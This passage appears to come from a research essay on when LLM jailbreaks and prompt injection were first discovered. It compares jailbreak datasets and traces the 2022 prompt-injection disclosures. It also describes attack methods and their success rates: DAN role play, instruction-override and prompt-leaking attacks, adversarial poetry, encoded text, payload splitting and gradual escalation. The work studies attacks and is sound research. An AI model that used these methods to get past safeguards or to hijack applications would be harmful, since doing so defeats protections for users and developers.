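| Dataset: AwesomeChatGPTPrompts | 2 | No dates |
| Dataset: OCR-Prompts | 0 | No dates |

The team relied mostly on users' own labels. They took posts with a jailbreak tag from r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, and considered every post on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. A program then extracted text in the format people usually used to share prompts, and two of the researchers checked the results. To find Discord servers, the team searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked at the 20 largest results, and kept the six with channels for collecting prompts.

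In the archive, 803 accounts shared at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of them did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept sharing them for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most productive account, on Discord, refined and posted 36 prompts over 250 days.

Most jailbreaks appeared on Reddit or Discord first. Those that later reached websites did so after an average of 23 days. Jailbreaks that never left Discord have no delay to measure, so the average cannot include them.

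One group of prompts, which the team named "Anarchy", spread much more slowly. It started on Discord on 3 April 2023 and took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, which works out to 21 July and 23 August. The delay was apparently deliberate, as messages on Discord asked members not to share the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. Anyone who searched only Reddit would have dated "Anarchy" almost five months too late.

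Reddit was also a poor place to look for obscure prompts that worked well. The team tested 129 prompts from outside the most popular groups, and 16 of them succeeded more than 95% of the time. Eight of the 16 came from Discord, six from websites and two from Reddit.

The best place to search also changes with the date. From December 2022 to August 2023, Reddit and Discord together supplied 62% to 100% of each month's jailbreak prompts. From September 2023, more than 75% came from websites, mainly because people had moved to sites like FlowGPT. For a claim about late 2023, a search limited to Reddit and Discord misses most of the surviving prompts.

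### How the archive runs late

A good test of an archive is to look up a discovery whose date is known. The earliest DAN-type prompt that Shen and colleagues found is from r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on 8 January 2023, 25 days after the first DAN exchange. By then Reddit users had revised the prompt at least once.

An error of 25 days is larger than the average delay of 23 days between a jailbreak appearing on Reddit or Discord and appearing on the websites. If the archive dated other jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord equally late but dated them correctly on websites, the true average delay would be about twice as long. If it dated them late on websites too, the errors would partly cancel out. The averages alone don't show which of these happened.

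The way the team selected posts probably explains much of the lateness. They collected posts from r/ChatGPT going back to the day it opened, but the first prompt they took from it dates from February 2023. They examined 163,549 posts and extracted 176 jailbreak prompts. The team would have missed a jailbreak from December 2022 if its author had not tagged it, perhaps because the tag did not exist yet. They could also have missed it because the author posted a screenshot or wrote the prompt in an ordinary paragraph. The team extracted prompts from the posts that open a thread, so an idea that first came up in a reply would be missing too.

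Twitter is almost absent as well, though people posted some of the first ChatGPT jailbreaks there. The archive includes Twitter material only through the OCR-Prompts dataset, which contains 50 prompts that other researchers had extracted from images on Twitter and Reddit. None of those prompts was a jailbreak. The archive has fewer than ten jailbreak prompts for all of December 2022, while the two LessWrong round-ups from the first week of that month together describe more than ten methods.

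These limitations matter little for Shen and colleagues' purpose, which was to describe a year of jailbreaking rather than find the first example of anything. They become a problem when someone treats the earliest date in the data as the date of discovery. An investigator could get a better estimate from the same raw posts by ignoring the tags and reading everything from December 2022 that mentions a character, a mode or a refusal.

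### Grouping by wording

To find related prompts, Shen and colleagues compared all 1,405 with one another by edit distance (or Levenshtein distance), the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The usual way to convert this distance into a similarity score is to divide it by the length of the longer text and subtract the result from 1, so identical texts score 1.

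The team linked two prompts if their similarity was above 0.5, which kept about 4,500 of nearly a million possible pairs. They then used the Louvain algorithm, a standard method for finding groups of items with many links to each other and few to the rest, and got 131 clusters. Three other algorithms produced between 127 and 140, so the number does not depend much on the algorithm, though it could well depend on the 0.5 cut-off.

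This method is good at finding copies but bad at finding the same idea in new words. "Pretend to be a pirate" and "Pretend to be a parrot" differ by four edits out of 22 characters, so they score 0.82. "Act like a buccaneer" means nearly the same as the first prompt but scores below 0.4 against it. A cut-off of 0.5 therefore links the first two prompts and leaves the third unlinked.

Length causes a further problem. If somebody copies a whole prompt word for word into a text more than twice as long, the score on the usual scale falls below 0.5, because more than half of the longer text is new. This is realistic, because prompts grew longer over the year. The cluster that contains the early DAN prompts averages 426 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), while another popular cluster, "Advanced", averages 934. An average prompt from the first cluster, pasted unchanged into an average-length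 prompt from the second, would score at most about 0.46.

The results show both effects, or something like them. Among the 11 largest clusters, "dan" is the most distinctive word in four, and a fifth has "betterdan" among its keywords. Under the previous section's definition of the class, these are mostly variations on one idea. Someone who counted each cluster as a separate discovery would count role play several times, though it was perhaps discovered once and then reworded many times. They would also date each cluster from when its wording appeared, not from when the idea was discovered.

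The most typical prompt in a cluster may differ from the earliest one. Shen and colleagues print the prompt most similar to the others in the early DAN cluster. It includes a points game, which Reddit users added to DAN in February 2023, after the cluster had begun. Researchers therefore have to read the earliest post to learn what the first finder knew.

### PrompTrend and the claim of "weeks or months"

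*PrompTrend* (Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically collects jailbreaks from online communities. It monitors Reddit, Discord, GitHub, X and security forums, and keeps posts that contain enough terms from a list of 127. A language model then checks each post for relevance. From January to May 2025 the system produced 352 candidates, of which 312 were readable. Removing duplicates left 198 finds.

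Discord supplied 85 of these (42.9%), Reddit 62, GitHub 36 and security forums 15. X, the fifth platform under watch, supplied none. It seems unlikely that nobody on X posted a jailbreak in five months, so the system probably missed some. Gasmi and colleagues also write that their filters let through 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, which is hard to reconcile with 352 candidates. The list of terms is a more general worry, because a really new kind of attack is the most likely to be described in words that are not on any list. The team updated the list as new terms appeared, but they could only add a term after someone had noticed the attack.

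To remove duplicates, Gasmi and colleagues compared the meaning of prompts instead of their wording. A program converted each prompt into a long list of numbers representing its meaning, and the team treated two prompts as duplicates if their lists had a cosine similarity, a measure of how nearly they point in the same direction, above 0.85. This method is more likely to match the pirate prompt with the buccaneer prompt. But a jailbreak's meaning includes its topic as well as its trick, so two prompts that request the same forbidden thing by different methods can score high, while two that use the same method on different topics can score low. A person still has to decide whether two prompts work for the same reason.

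In their discussion, Gasmi and colleagues describe Discord's 42.9% as its share of "first-seen" jailbreaks, but their data can't support this. They took a snapshot of what was online during the study, and a prompt they found on Discord might have been on Reddit, or in a paper, a year earlier. Their diagram of a jailbreak spreading from one platform to another shows an invented example.

The paper also claims that communities find vulnerabilities "often weeks or months before" formal security assessments do, which would matter a great deal for estimates of discovery lag. The only support it gives is a reference to Shen and colleagues. Their study does report delays of 23, 109 and 142 days, but these are delays between one online community or website and another. The study did not measure how far communities were ahead of researchers or formal assessments.

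Gasmi and colleagues give DAN as an example of a jailbreak that users had refined well before anyone formally analysed it. The example is fair, since Liu and colleagues' measurements came about five months later. They also mention role play in general, a weaker example because of Anthropic's earlier paper. So "weeks or months" is true of at least one famous prompt. To tell whether it is "often" true, we would need a list of failures with the earliest community and formal records of each, and *PrompTrend* has none.

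### Dates from a web archive

Jailbreak Chat is no longer maintained, but the Wayback Machine kept copies. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) recovered 188 snapshots of the site's data, dated from 26 February to 27 December 2023. Each snapshot recorded the votes for and against every prompt. They kept the 76 prompts that suited their purpose.

The snapshots are uneven, with several on some days and none on others. They also start late. Liu and colleagues had found a prompt on the site dated 11 February, 15 days before the first snapshot. That date comes from the site's own record, and the snapshot proves only that a copy existed by 26 February.

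Piet and colleagues then deliberately made their dates even later. They wanted to train a program to detect jailbreaks as fashions changed, so they needed to know when people were using each prompt. They treated the day a prompt's vote total peaked as the day it appeared, and discarded its earlier votes. A prompt posted in March that peaked in June would enter their dataset in June. This suits a study of detectors, but researchers should check any date in that part of the dataset against the original snapshot before using it to calculate a discovery lag.

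They also went through the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues had collected, and were unimpressed with the labels. After removing duplicates they had 2,674 entries, which is more than Shen's 1,405, and they do not explain the difference. They threw out 1,036 from FlowGPT because these were long role-play stories for producing explicit content and could not be reused for other requests. After further checks they kept about 900.

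This seems to conflict with Shen's own test, in which three people labelled 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly, but the two teams asked different questions. Shen's labellers decided whether a prompt was a jailbreak, while Piet and colleagues wanted universal jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request. A role-play story that gets a model to write only one kind of forbidden text is still a jailbreak, and somebody tracing the history of role play would want to keep it. But some of the other prompts that Piet and colleagues rejected were harmless, or contained a harmful request with no jailbreak, so the relabelling is mainly a reason to read the earliest few entries before relying on their dates.

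Piet and colleagues took examples of harmless requests from WildChat, a collection of timestamped conversations between real users and a chatbot, and also found 54 jailbreaks there. The users may never have posted these jailbreaks anywhere, but the conversations are dated. Such logs are rarely public. Where they are, they can show that someone was using a method before anybody wrote about it.

### Records that have gone

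An archive copies a post some time after it appears, and can preserve a deleted post only if the deletion came after the copy. Copying has also become harder. Reddit limited Pushshift's access in 2023, and Shen and colleagues used Pushshift only for posts up to March of that year, then switched to Arctic Shift. According to IBTimes UK's *Reddit Unveils AI-Powered Moderation Tools To Help Enforce Rules*, Reddit has since blocked public web archives, restricted the old version of its site to people with accounts, and announced further limits on the API that outside programs use to read posts. Web archives may therefore be unable to fill gaps in the Reddit archives.

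Whole communities can disappear too. r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members when Shen and colleagues studied it, and it supplied more of their jailbreak prompts than any other subreddit. PiunikaWeb (2025), a small technology news site, reported that Reddit banned the subreddit on 18 December 2025, when it had over 229,000 users. The notice on the closed page cited a breach of Rule 8 of Reddit's content policy. That rule forbids breaking the site or interfering with it, which does not obviously cover prompts aimed at another company's chatbot. PiunikaWeb repeated a guess that the ban was related to Reddit's data deals with AI companies, but offered no evidence for it.

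Anyone checking a claim about that community now depends on copies made before the ban. Shen's dataset is one such copy, but its prompts stop in November 2023, two years before the community closed. Arctic Shift may hold more.

PiunikaWeb also reported that members were moving to Discord, and that X had changed its terms so that, from 15 January 2026, users could lose their accounts for jailbreaking. If the report is accurate, more recent finds will be harder to date than those of 2023, because conversations have moved from public pages to servers that search engines don't index. The six Discord servers in Shen's study were all advertised in a public directory, and nobody knows how many others were not.

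Records are unlikely to be lost at random. About nine in ten of Shen's clusters were small, averaging two sources, two accounts and 42 days. The large clusters averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. A popular prompt leaves copies in many places, so it can usually still be found if one copy is lost. But it began as a single post, and if that post is lost, the earliest surviving copy will date from when the prompt was already spreading. Finds that never spread may leave no record, which affects any average calculated from those that survive.

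It is hard to tell how much private groups knew. Gasmi and colleagues rated the risk of each of their 198 finds from 0 to 100, and the highest score was 47. They suggest that people keep the most dangerous methods in private research or criminal forums. They may be right, but the low scores could also mean that nobody had found anything more dangerous, or that the scale seldom produces high scores. Their study covered only public forums in English, so its data can't show which explanation is correct.

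## Checking whether later finds were independent: prompt injection

The time between two finds is a discovery lag only if the later finder did not learn of the failure from the earlier finder. Suppose Ann posts a weakness on 1 March, Ben reads her post and publishes a variation on 8 March, and Carla, who has heard of neither, finds the weakness on 1 September. The seven days between Ann and Ben show how fast the news travelled. If Ann had kept quiet, Ben would have had nothing to vary, and Carla would have been the next to find the weakness. The lag is therefore the 184 days between Ann's post and Carla's find.

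People like Carla are hard to find, though. After a post goes viral, most people who might have found the weakness on their own have already heard of it, so nobody can tell how long they would have taken. A lag is easier to observe when the first finder keeps the weakness private for a while. This apparently happened with prompt injection, in which an outsider's text overrides the instructions of an application's developer. A startup says it reported the failure to OpenAI in May 2022, four months before Twitter users made it famous.

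### Signs of copying

An investigator should first ask whether the later finder could have learned of the earlier find. Anyone could have copied a find from a popular tweet, but one described only in a private email would have had to leak first.

Shared wording is good evidence of copying if the words are arbitrary. Two early guides to DAN open with nearly the same sentences, which can hardly be a coincidence. Shared wording is much weaker evidence if most people would have chosen those words anyway.

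An author who cites an earlier find knew of it by the time of publication, but may have learned of it after making the same discovery alone. A missing citation is only weak evidence of independence, because people forget where they got an idea and tweets rarely include references.

Suppose people independently find a certain weakness about once every 100 days. The chance of at least one independent find in the three days after a viral post is then 1 − e^(−3/100), or about 3%. If ten people post the weakness in those three days, nearly all of them must have got it from the viral post or from one another. But this assumes that finds come at a steady rate. When a developer releases a new model, many people try the same things on it at once, so two finds close together may both be independent.

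A finder's own account is most believable when it credits others, as when the student who wrote DAN said that other people's "evil" characters had inspired him. A finder's claim to have been first needs support from another source.

### The events of 2022

Before ChatGPT, developers could already pay to build applications on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, and those applications were open to prompt injection.

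According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the startup emailed OpenAI about the weakness at 4:11 pm on 3 May 2022, and OpenAI confirmed receipt half an hour later. Preamble's chief executive, Jon Cefalu, had found the weakness. In September, he and seven co-authors described "a major security vulnerability" in GPT-3 in *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch et al., 2022).

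Six days later Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3 abandoned a translation to follow instructions in the text it was translating. Willison (2022) named the problem the next day in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In November Perez and Ribeiro (2022) tested such attacks systematically in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. Willison (2025) drew attention to an earlier tweet, from 13 May 2022, in which a user called @himbodhisattva had asked whether a "prompt-injection attack" on applications built on GPT-3 was possible.

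| Date in 2022 | Who | What they did | Hobbyist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 May | Jon Cefalu | Reported the failure privately to OpenAI | No, he ran an AI safety startup |
| 13 May | @himbodhisattva | Asked on Twitter whether such an attack was possible | Unknown |
| 5 September | Branch and colleagues | Submitted their paper | Not Cefalu; the paper was formal research |
| 11 September | Riley Goodside | Posted working examples on Twitter | Possibly |
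| 12 September | Simon Willison | Named the problem | Unclear, he was starting to build software on such models |
| 15 September onwards | Twitter users | Attacked a recruitment startup's new bot | Probably, in most cases |
| 22 September | Preamble | Made its May report public | No |
| 17 November | Perez and Ribeiro | Submitted their paper | No, they published it as research |

Goodside's date comes from Willison, who wrote "yesterday" on 12 September, so it could be off by a day because of time zones. Goodside is the best candidate for a hobbyist who found prompt injection without help, but posting on Twitter doesn't show he was one, since people also tweet about their work. The earlier recorded find was certainly professional.

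### Whether Goodside found it independently

Goodside could have learned of prompt injection from Cefalu's email, from the September paper or from the tweet in May.

The email is the least likely source. Only Preamble and OpenAI are known to have had it, and there is no sign of a leak. Preamble's *Responsible Disclosure of AI Vulnerabilities* says the problem went viral "when more researchers found the vulnerability", which treats the September finds as new discoveries. Preamble would have gained credit by saying the others had copied it, so this concession deserves some weight, although Preamble could not know everything Goodside had read.

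The paper is a more realistic source for Goodside's find. Branch and colleagues submitted it on 5 September, and preprints usually go online within a few days. But a casual reader would not have learned the trick from the title and abstract. They mention handcrafted examples and a loss of quality in classifying text, but don't explain that an outsider's text can override the developer's instructions. Goodside would have had to open the paper and recognise what mattered in it. His examples also used translation, while Preamble says it found the weakness in classification tasks. That difference is weak evidence of independence, because someone copying an attack can easily try it on another task.

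The tweet had been public for four months. Goodside could have seen it, but he would still have had to work out an attack and show that it succeeded.

He probably discovered the attack independently. If he learned of it from the paper, the case contains no independent demonstration, and would show only that nobody is known to have made one in the 125 days between Cefalu's email and the paper.

*Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), a guide from the security firm NCC Group, credits Cefalu with reporting the vulnerability to OpenAI and says that Goodside then "publicly released" it. This wording could imply that Goodside published Cefalu's discovery, but nothing else in the record supports this, and Cefalu and his co-authors had already submitted their own paper when Goodside went public.

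### The people who followed Goodside

Willison opened his post with Goodside's examples and credited him for them, so the post is not a rediscovery, and he never presented it as one. He added his own attack, which got GPT-3 to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. He built this on Goodside's idea within a day, so we can't use it to estimate how long he would have needed without that idea.

The same goes for the Twitter users who attacked the recruitment startup's bot, which used GPT-3 to reply to tweets about remote work. Willison describes "a furious wave" of attacks in which people made the bot threaten the president or repeat its instructions. The attacks began four days after Goodside's posts and used the approach he had shown. Counting each attacker as a separate finder would overestimate how often people discover prompt injection independently.

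### A question asked ten days later

Whether @himbodhisattva's find was independent is harder to judge. The tweet came ten days after Cefalu's email and described making the model believe it had finished its task, then asking it to repeat its original instructions. @himbodhisattva had no known access to the email and used the term "prompt injection", while Preamble was calling the attack "command injection".

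Both names come from a comparison with SQL injection, an old attack on websites in which a visitor types a database command into a form that expects ordinary text, and the site runs it. Preamble, @himbodhisattva and Willison all made this comparison. That isn't strong evidence of copying, because many programmers know SQL injection and could see that GPT-3 applications mixed outsiders' text with instructions in the same careless way. When the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier posted about the attack in September, one of his readers compared it to malicious macros in Word documents. Another wrote that people had known since the late 1960s that computers confuse data with instructions.

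A shared name can be weak evidence that a later finder knew of the earlier find. Willison called "prompt injection" the "obvious name" in 2022, and in 2025 he credited @himbodhisattva with coining it four months before he did. He had no reason to give up the credit if he doubted that he had been second. He may have seen @himbodhisattva's tweet and forgotten it, but two people could easily have arrived at an obvious name separately.

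Whether the tweet counts as a find depends on the standard. @himbodhisattva asked a question and showed no result, so the tweet falls below the lowest of the four grades, an accidental success. But the idea was right, and specific enough for a reader to try. It was to get the model to reveal its instructions, a different output from the one in Preamble's classification tasks. If revealing hidden instructions counts as a separate technique, @himbodhisattva was the first person known to suggest it, and Willison published a working example 122 days later.

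A person who tested the idea in May could also have failed and given up. Perez and Ribeiro later tried three wordings for extracting an application's instructions. The best worked 23.6% of the time and the worst 2.9%.

### The two papers

Cefalu co-wrote the paper by Branch and colleagues, so it cannot be an independent rediscovery of what he found. The 125 days between his email and the paper's submission are how long his own group took to publish.

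Perez and Ribeiro submitted their paper 73 days after that, when prompt injection had been a popular subject for two months. They called their testing program PromptInject and one of their two attacks "prompt leaking". Willison had written about prompt injection and a "prompt leak attack" 66 days earlier. They also told the model to disregard what came before, as Goodside had. Any one of these similarities could be a coincidence, but together, after so much publicity, they make it very likely that Perez and Ribeiro knew of the September posts. They name no earlier finder in their abstract, but abstracts rarely do. They may or may not have known of the work by Branch and colleagues, which did not use the term "prompt injection" in its title or abstract.

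Their contribution was to measure how often the attack worked. They took 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website and tried to make each one print text the attacker had chosen, which they called goal hijacking. On text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, this succeeded 58.6% of the time when the target text was a hostile sentence and 70% when it was a harmless one. With the hostile sentence, it succeeded 30.5% of the time on the previous version, text-davinci-001, and 13.8% on the smallest model they tested.

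Preamble says that Cefalu made his find on the Davinci-002 model, where the attack was about twice as likely to work as on its predecessor. A more vulnerable model makes it easier for many people to discover the same attack at around the same time. This could explain how two people who apparently had no contact thought of prompt injection within ten days of each other.

### The evidence for the May report

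Schneier, Willison and Selvi have all accepted that Cefalu was first, but they seem to have relied on the same source, the company Preamble, and if so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Cefalu commented on Schneier's post, *Prompt Injection/Extraction Attacks against AI Systems* (2022), that he had discovered the problem on 3 May and reported it that day. On 13 October Schneier added a link to more details from "the researcher who discovered the problem". Willison learned of the September paper from upwardbound, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News whose profile describes a researcher at Preamble. Selvi wrote in December, after Preamble had published its story.

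Preamble also has an interest in being credited with the discovery, because being first is good advertising for an AI safety business. In a comment on another blog, Cefalu wrote that he had "personally" discovered the vulnerability first, and signed with his title and the slogan "AI Safety as a Service".

Preamble has published images of the emails, including OpenAI's confirmation of receipt. Images are easy to fake, but inventing an exchange with OpenAI would be a serious risk, because OpenAI could check its inbox and expose the fake. The September paper is stronger evidence, because a preprint server recorded its date and Preamble could not have changed it later. If the paper covers the same failure, as Willison thought it did, Cefalu knew of prompt injection at least six days before Goodside's posts. Eight people need time to run experiments and write them up, so he probably knew of it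 at least weeks earlier. Only the claim that he knew in May depends on the emails, which are probably genuine.

### The resulting lags

| From | To | Days | What the interval measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cefalu's report, 3 May | @himbodhisattva's question, 13 May | 10 | Discovery lag, if an untested idea counts as a find |
| Cefalu's report, 3 May | Goodside's posts, 11 September | 131 | Discovery lag, if only a demonstration counts |
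| Branch and colleagues, 5 September | Perez and Ribeiro, 17 November | 73 | Publication-only lag |
| Goodside's posts, 11 September | Perez and Ribeiro, 17 November | 67 | Time from public demonstration to systematic measurement |

The lag was 73 days measured between papers and 131 days measured between demonstrations, so the published record understates it by 58 days. The papers leave out the four months in which Preamble and OpenAI knew of the attack and the public did not. Even if the two numbers had matched, 73 days would be a poor estimate, because Perez and Ribeiro almost certainly did not find the attack independently.

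If the tweet counts, the comparison reverses, and the papers make the lag look seven times too long. The 131-day figure is better for a history of who discovered prompt injection, since asking whether an attack is possible differs from finding that it works. The ten-day figure is safer for deciding how long a discovery will stay secret, because an attacker who had @himbodhisattva's idea could have tested it the same afternoon and told nobody.

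Even the longer figure is known only because Cefalu made his report public. He wrote on 23 September that he was doing so because of that month's news and because people were now using the attack "in the wild". Without Goodside's posts he might have waited much longer. Preamble adds that the weakness had no quick fix. If OpenAI had repaired it in June, Goodside's examples would have failed and there would have been no second demonstration. Private reports that lead to a repair may therefore leave no lag to measure.

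Other private finds may never surface. If somebody else demonstrated the attack in July and kept quiet, the lag after Cefalu's find was shorter than 131 days. Somebody may also have found prompt injection before Cefalu and told no one. If that happened on 1 April, for example, Cefalu was the rediscoverer and the lag was 32 days.

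## Comparing dates across other failures

Several people worked out when role play and prompt injection were first discovered, because both became famous. Other failures are less well documented. Where the records allow a comparison, hobbyists and researchers sometimes found the same failure within weeks of each other, but for poetry the gap was almost three years.

### Poems in December 2022

People were using poems to jailbreak ChatGPT within days of its release. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* lists the method, as does *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, a round-up dated 5 December 2022. The round-up reports that asking for the forbidden answer in verse worked some of the time, though ChatGPT needed a reminder of what it was supposed to be writing. The round-up suggests that the poem gave ChatGPT "plausible deniability".

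The date is well supported. The post includes the date it was written, and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, has a second copy, *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features* (2022). That copy is labeled only with the year, so it confirms 2022 but not the day.

The trick often failed. On 10 December Benjamin Wittes asked ChatGPT for antisemitic poems and it kept refusing, as he and a co-author later recalled in Lawfare. The most he got was a poem about a banker with a big nose. But on 28 February, the blog post *I am the Lorax, I speak for the ChatGPTs* (2023) described getting ChatGPT to write an offensive poem in the style of a children's author. The blogger, who at first assumed the trick was fake, got the idea from a friend who had seen similar output online, so this was not an independent find. It shows only that the trick was circulating and could still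 work 85 days after the test on 5 December.

A forum essay from September 2024 also involved a poem. Its author started with a harmless poem, asked Meta's chatbot for stronger versions turn by turn, and learned only afterwards that Meta's researchers had described the same gradual escalation in their paper on the Llama 3 models. By the author's own account, this was an independent rediscovery, but the method rediscovered was escalation, and the poem was just convenient material for it.

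### What the 2025 paper measured

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 19 November 2025) finally measured how well poetry works as a jailbreak. It tested 25 models from nine developers, sending each request once with no follow-up.

They first wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, each expressing a forbidden request through imagery. Eight concerned weapons of mass destruction, six hacking, three manipulation and three an AI system escaping human control. The models gave unsafe answers in 310 of 500 trials (62%). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to all 20 poems, and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano gave none.

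The second, much larger test used 1,200 harmful requests from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. The team had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, turn each request into verse, then sent both versions to all 25 models, which produced about 60,000 answers. The attack success rate was 8.08% for the prose and 43.07% for the verse. It rose from 10% to 72% for DeepSeek's models, but only from 2% to 5% for Anthropic's. For one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, it fell from 2.27% to 0.60%, so "universal" in the title slightly overstates the result.

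The larger test is better evidence than the smaller one, although the smaller test's 62% success rate attracted more attention. The smaller test gives no success rate for the same requests in prose, so it cannot show how much the verse added. Bisconti and colleagues also call its 20 poems the "top 20", which suggests that they chose them from a larger set. The 1,200 requests in the larger test have a prose comparison, and nobody selected them for working well.

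Even so, several things could have affected the result of the larger test:

- Three language models judged whether each answer was unsafe, and all three were also among the 25 being tested. DeepSeek-R1 was a poet, a judge and a test subject.
- Five people checked 600 of the answers and mostly agreed with the judges. But Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge that such judges tend to call too many answers harmful, which sits badly with their claim that the true success rates are probably higher than the ones they report.
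- Turning a request into a poem changes more than its form. It adds metaphor, makes the request vaguer and replaces the benchmark's wording with DeepSeek-R1's. The team did not test a version that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded in ordinary prose, so nobody knows how much of the rise came from verse as such.

A few weeks later, the Brazilian linguist João Queiroz raised some of the same problems in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025). He points out that the team never separated metre, rhyme, line breaks and figures of speech, so the study cannot show which of them matters. He suspects that experimental prose might work even better. He also complains that the study lacks figures by model and by type of risk, but it reports both.

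Bisconti and colleagues withheld the poems for safety reasons. Bruce Schneier disagreed in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* (Schneier on Security) and said they should release their data. Withholding the poems makes the result harder to repeat and makes it harder to establish who found it first. Anyone who finds an old forum post with a request in verse cannot compare it with the 2025 poems to see whether the two work in the same way.

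### Two tricks with poems

In December 2022, hobbyists made an ordinary request and asked for the answer as a poem, while in 2025 researchers wrote the request itself as a poem. Because these are different tricks, the 1,080 days from 5 December 2022 to 19 November 2025 don't measure how far hobbyists were ahead of researchers on adversarial poetry.

The 2022 and 2025 tricks may not work for the same reason. In 2023, Wei and colleagues tested several attacks that restrict the style of the answer, for instance by forbidding long words. They argued that a model following such a restriction is unlikely to produce its standard refusal, which is in professional prose. That explanation fits the 2022 trick, since a stock refusal is not in verse. The 2025 trick looks more like mismatched generalisation, in which the model can interpret a request but its safety training covered too few requests of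 that form. Bisconti and colleagues lean towards this explanation, though they did not look inside any model to check it. Both tricks may also depend on both causes. Running the two on the same models with the same requests would be an inexpensive way to find out.

If the two tricks are different failures, the 2022 trick did not go unmeasured for three years. The closest measured trick is Wei's restriction on long words and punctuation, which succeeded 22% of the time on GPT-4, 25% on Claude v1.3 and 69% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 3% or less for plain requests. Wei's paper came out in July 2023, between 208 and 238 days after the test of 5 December 2022.

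The same paper includes an attack called "poems", which would turn up in a keyword search but is a bad match, because Wei and colleagues asked for several harmless poems as a distraction and wanted the forbidden answer in prose. The attack succeeded 12% of the time on both GPT-4 and Claude v1.3.

No dated post from 2022 or 2023 has turned up in which the request itself is in verse. Somebody may have tried it without leaving a record. It may also have worked badly on the models of the time. In the 2025 tests, smaller models often refused more than larger ones from the same developer, and Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand metaphorical requests. If so, early ChatGPT could have been too poor at interpreting such requests for the trick to work.

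So hobbyists deserve credit for showing, in the first week of December 2022, that poetry could get ChatGPT to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Bisconti and colleagues added requests written in verse, a comparison with prose on a large set of requests, and the finding that many models still had the weakness three years later. They reasonably describe their contribution as examining verse in more detail than anyone before. Their survey of earlier work cites papers on role play, persuasion and style, but none of the December 2022 posts.

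### Disguised text

Another way to change a request's form is to change its letters, by using a code or swapping in similar-looking symbols. People got encoded requests past ChatGPT soon after its release. Another example comes from a Twitter thread in which Storey (2023) tried to bring back "Sydney", a personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot had shown before Microsoft limited the length of its conversations. He first jailbroke ChatGPT and asked it for help. It produced a line of words in disguised letters, which he included in his prompt to Bing. The archived thread dates his test to 2:47 pm Eastern time on 24 February 2023.

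Storey believed that the line exploited "hidden patterns in GPT weights". A simpler explanation is that the unusual lettering could have slipped past safety training that mostly covered normal spelling. The lettering may also have made no difference. Storey didn't report trying the same words in ordinary letters, and when Wei and colleagues replaced letters with numbers and symbols, the attack succeeded on only three of 32 requests (9%) on GPT-4, compared with one for the plain requests, and on none on Claude v1.3. Encoding the whole request worked much better.

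Wei and colleagues also cite a post by Boaz Barak, who reported that GPT-4 would accept requests in Morse code. Their reference gives only the year, but it includes the post's address, and on Twitter that is enough to find the exact time. The long number in the address encodes it. To decode it:

1. Divide the number by 4,194,304 (which is 2²²) and drop the remainder.
2. Add 1,288,834,974,657.
3. Read the result as the number of milliseconds since the start of 1970.

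The number in Barak's citation dates the post to 3:29 am GMT on 20 March 2023. The same calculation dates Zack Witten's "Thread of known ChatGPT jailbreaks", another post in Wei's references, to 1 December 2022. The method also works for deleted tweets, because their citations still contain the number. It dates the first post of a thread but not the replies.

Barak is a computer scientist at Harvard, so his tweet is no evidence about hobbyists.

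### Split-up requests

A request can also get past a model's safeguards if the user breaks its sensitive words into pieces and has the model put them together. Kang and colleagues described this as "payload splitting" in a February 2023 paper on attacks that treat a language model like a computer program. A Reddit user, Nin_kat, posted what Wei and colleagues regard as the same trick, known on Reddit as "token smuggling". Learn Prompting, a guide to writing prompts, credits both without indicating who came first.

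The date of Nin_kat's post can be estimated from the serial number in its address. Reddit numbers its posts roughly in order, in base 36 (the digits 0 to 9, then the letters a to z). In decimal, the first DAN post, from 14 December 2022, is number 2,152,193,013, and Nin_kat's is number 2,228,445,271, about 76 million posts later. If people made between 1.2 and 1.8 million posts a day, which is only an assumption, Nin_kat posted between 25 January and 16 February 2023. Anyone with a Reddit archive could get a more precise date by looking up posts with nearby numbers.

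That range starts before February and ends in the middle of it, so we can't tell from it who published first. Even an exact date for the Reddit post would leave some doubt about who found the trick first, because the researchers must have known of it for some time before their paper appeared. The different names are a weak sign that neither copied the other. The two finds are so close together that it is safest to treat them as a tie.

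Wei and colleagues later automated the trick by having GPT-4 pick out the sensitive words. The automated version succeeded 34% of the time on GPT-4 and 59% on Claude v1.3, but did not work on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which apparently could not follow such complicated instructions.

### Pressure over several turns

Some attacks need a whole conversation. In one, the user asks for slightly more at each turn. An interviewee described this to Inie and colleagues in December 2022 or January 2023. The 2024 paper on this "foot-in-the-door" technique appeared between 335 and 761 days later, a wide range because neither date is exact.

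The public could read about the interview only when Inie and colleagues released their study in November 2023. In July 2023, Wei and colleagues had listed the effectiveness of "multi-round interactions" as an open question. They were well informed about jailbreaks, so this suggests they knew of no convincing measurement.

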